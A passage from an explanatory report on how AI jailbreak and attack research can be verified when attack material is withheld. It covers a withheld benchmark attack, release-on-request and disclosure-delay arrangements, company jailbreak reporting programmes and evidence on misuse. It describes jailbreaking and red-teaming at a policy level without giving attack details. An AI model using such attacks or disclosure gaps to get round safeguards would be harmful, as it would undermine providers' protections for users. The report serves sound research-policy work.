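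Outsiders can sometimes check a limit on an error without seeing the data. After the test, MLCommons discovered that one of the tested models, Qwen 2.5 7B, had also helped to generate the prompts for one attack. Let $R$ be that model's share of unsafe answers over all 11 attacks. If the affected attack had succeeded every time, the share over the other ten would be $(11R-1)/10$, so removing the attack would lower the rate by

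$$R-\frac{11R-1}{10}=\frac{1-R}{10}$$

If $R$ were 40%, for example, the rate would fall by at most six points. MLCommons states this bound and says the change wouldn't affect the model's grade. Finding the actual effect would require the withheld results for that attack.

A second team could also run a similar test, because the models' weights and the scoring rules are public and MLCommons chose its requests from a public collection of about 12,000. The team could use its own attacks and judge to check whether smaller models again lose more of their safety. This would replicate a finding, but only someone with access to the withheld material could reproduce a model's exact score.

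MLCommons could make later audits more convincing by publishing a hash of each withheld file now. An auditor could then confirm that the files hadn't changed since publication, and the hashes would reveal practically nothing about the attacks.

### Other arrangements

Authors of individual papers have used or proposed less restrictive arrangements. Each allows some claims to be reproduced.

| Arrangement | What a second team can reproduce | What it can't reproduce |
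|---|---|---|
| Release on request | Everything the released files cover, if the authors agree | Anything that depends on the original code, if they don't |
| Release after a fix | Results on models with public weights | The success rate on the service before the fix |
| Code without the successful inputs | The experiment as a whole | The exact successes reported in the paper |

#### Release on request

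Wang and colleagues don't publish their code because of the risk of misuse, but they invite researchers to contact the first author to discuss the implementation. Their paper describes the method in detail and gives the settings, hardware and running times. Another team could therefore write its own version and test it on the same public models without asking anyone. That team might not be able to rerun the original program, because Wang and colleagues don't promise to share the code.

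Pierazzi and colleagues made a firmer offer, giving other academic researchers access to their code and data through a private repository. Such access is useful because their main reported result, a 100% success rate, leaves out apps on which the modification software failed. A researcher with the code and data could calculate a success rate over all the apps attacked, including those failures.

Limited release evidently didn't prevent criticism of this attack. Scano and colleagues list its code as available, and when they re-examined the attack, they gave it a low rating for the share of altered apps that still work.

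This arrangement is weak because authors decide who may check their work, and they may change jobs or stop answering requests. An archive or a conference could hold the code and handle the requests instead, much as artifact committees already examine private files.

#### Release after telling the provider

In software security, researchers traditionally gave a company a few months to fix a weakness before publishing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies rarely offer a workable version of this. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, so they know the problem first-hand but also have a stake in the outcome.

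They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both companies' reward programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction forbid participants from publishing their findings without permission, and Anthropic's rule applies even to weaknesses it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper told SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request and received only an automated reply.

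If a ban on publication never ends, outsiders can't check any claim about the attack. A fixed delay is much better, because researchers can release everything afterwards. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is closer to a fixed delay. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, tell every affected company and set a limited delay.

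If the company fixes the weakness during even a short delay, the released code should fail against the service, so a second team can't reproduce the published success rate there. Authors who expect to delay release therefore need the same substitutes as those who attack a model that may be retired, especially saved responses and a parallel run on a public model.

A delay is also less useful if other people discover the same weakness in the meantime. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bachmeyer, 2026) argues against delays for software bugs found with language models, because several groups had independently reported the same bug while the first report was still confidential. This argument is weaker for commercial language models, because only the provider can change a hosted model, whereas volunteers can help to repair open-source software as soon as a bug is public.

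#### Code without the successful inputs

Authors can release the attack program but withhold the altered images or prompts that worked. A second team can then repeat the experiment and calculate its own success rate, but it can't confirm each original success or apply a different judge to the original answers. The archive that Chao and colleagues built for JailbreakBench stores prompts and answers but doesn't require the program that found them, so a second team can check the original results but may not be able to rerun the attack.

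Releasing an attack program but withholding the inputs it found gives more protection when the program takes a long time to find new ones. Wang and colleagues generated 10,000 altered pieces of code in eight hours on one GPU, or about one every three seconds. If they had released the program, withholding those examples would have achieved almost nothing. Withholding makes more sense for slow attacks, such as the audio attacks in *SoundBreak*.

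### Evidence on requests and misuse

Nobody seems to have measured how often researchers who publish attacks answer requests for code. The closest figure comes from a study of machine learning in general, in which Raff asked authors for help in reproducing 50 papers without their code and received replies for 26. Authors may well be more cautious about sending a stranger a working attack.

The question is becoming more important because the share of papers with public code fell in 2025, after several years of growth, at all five of the leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences examined in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026). With fairly little effort, researchers could request the code for every attack paper that offers it privately, then count how many authors reply and how many of the programs run.

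There also seems to be no public evidence that anyone has used code released with an attack paper to cause real harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to use jailbreaks and that Russian cybercriminals have used them. These reports show that jailbreaks are a real danger, but don't link them to research code. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because an investigator who finds a harmful prompt may be unable to tell whether it came from a paper, an online forum or the attacker's own experiments.

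Published ideas can help attackers. One study combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of widely effective jailbreaks in two of four leading models. However, this also means that attackers would still have plenty of other material if the code for one new attack were withheld.

Providers are in the best position to find out how much the code itself adds to attacks. They could search their records for prompts that match a published program's output, compare the counts before and after its release, and publish the totals without revealing anything about individual users.
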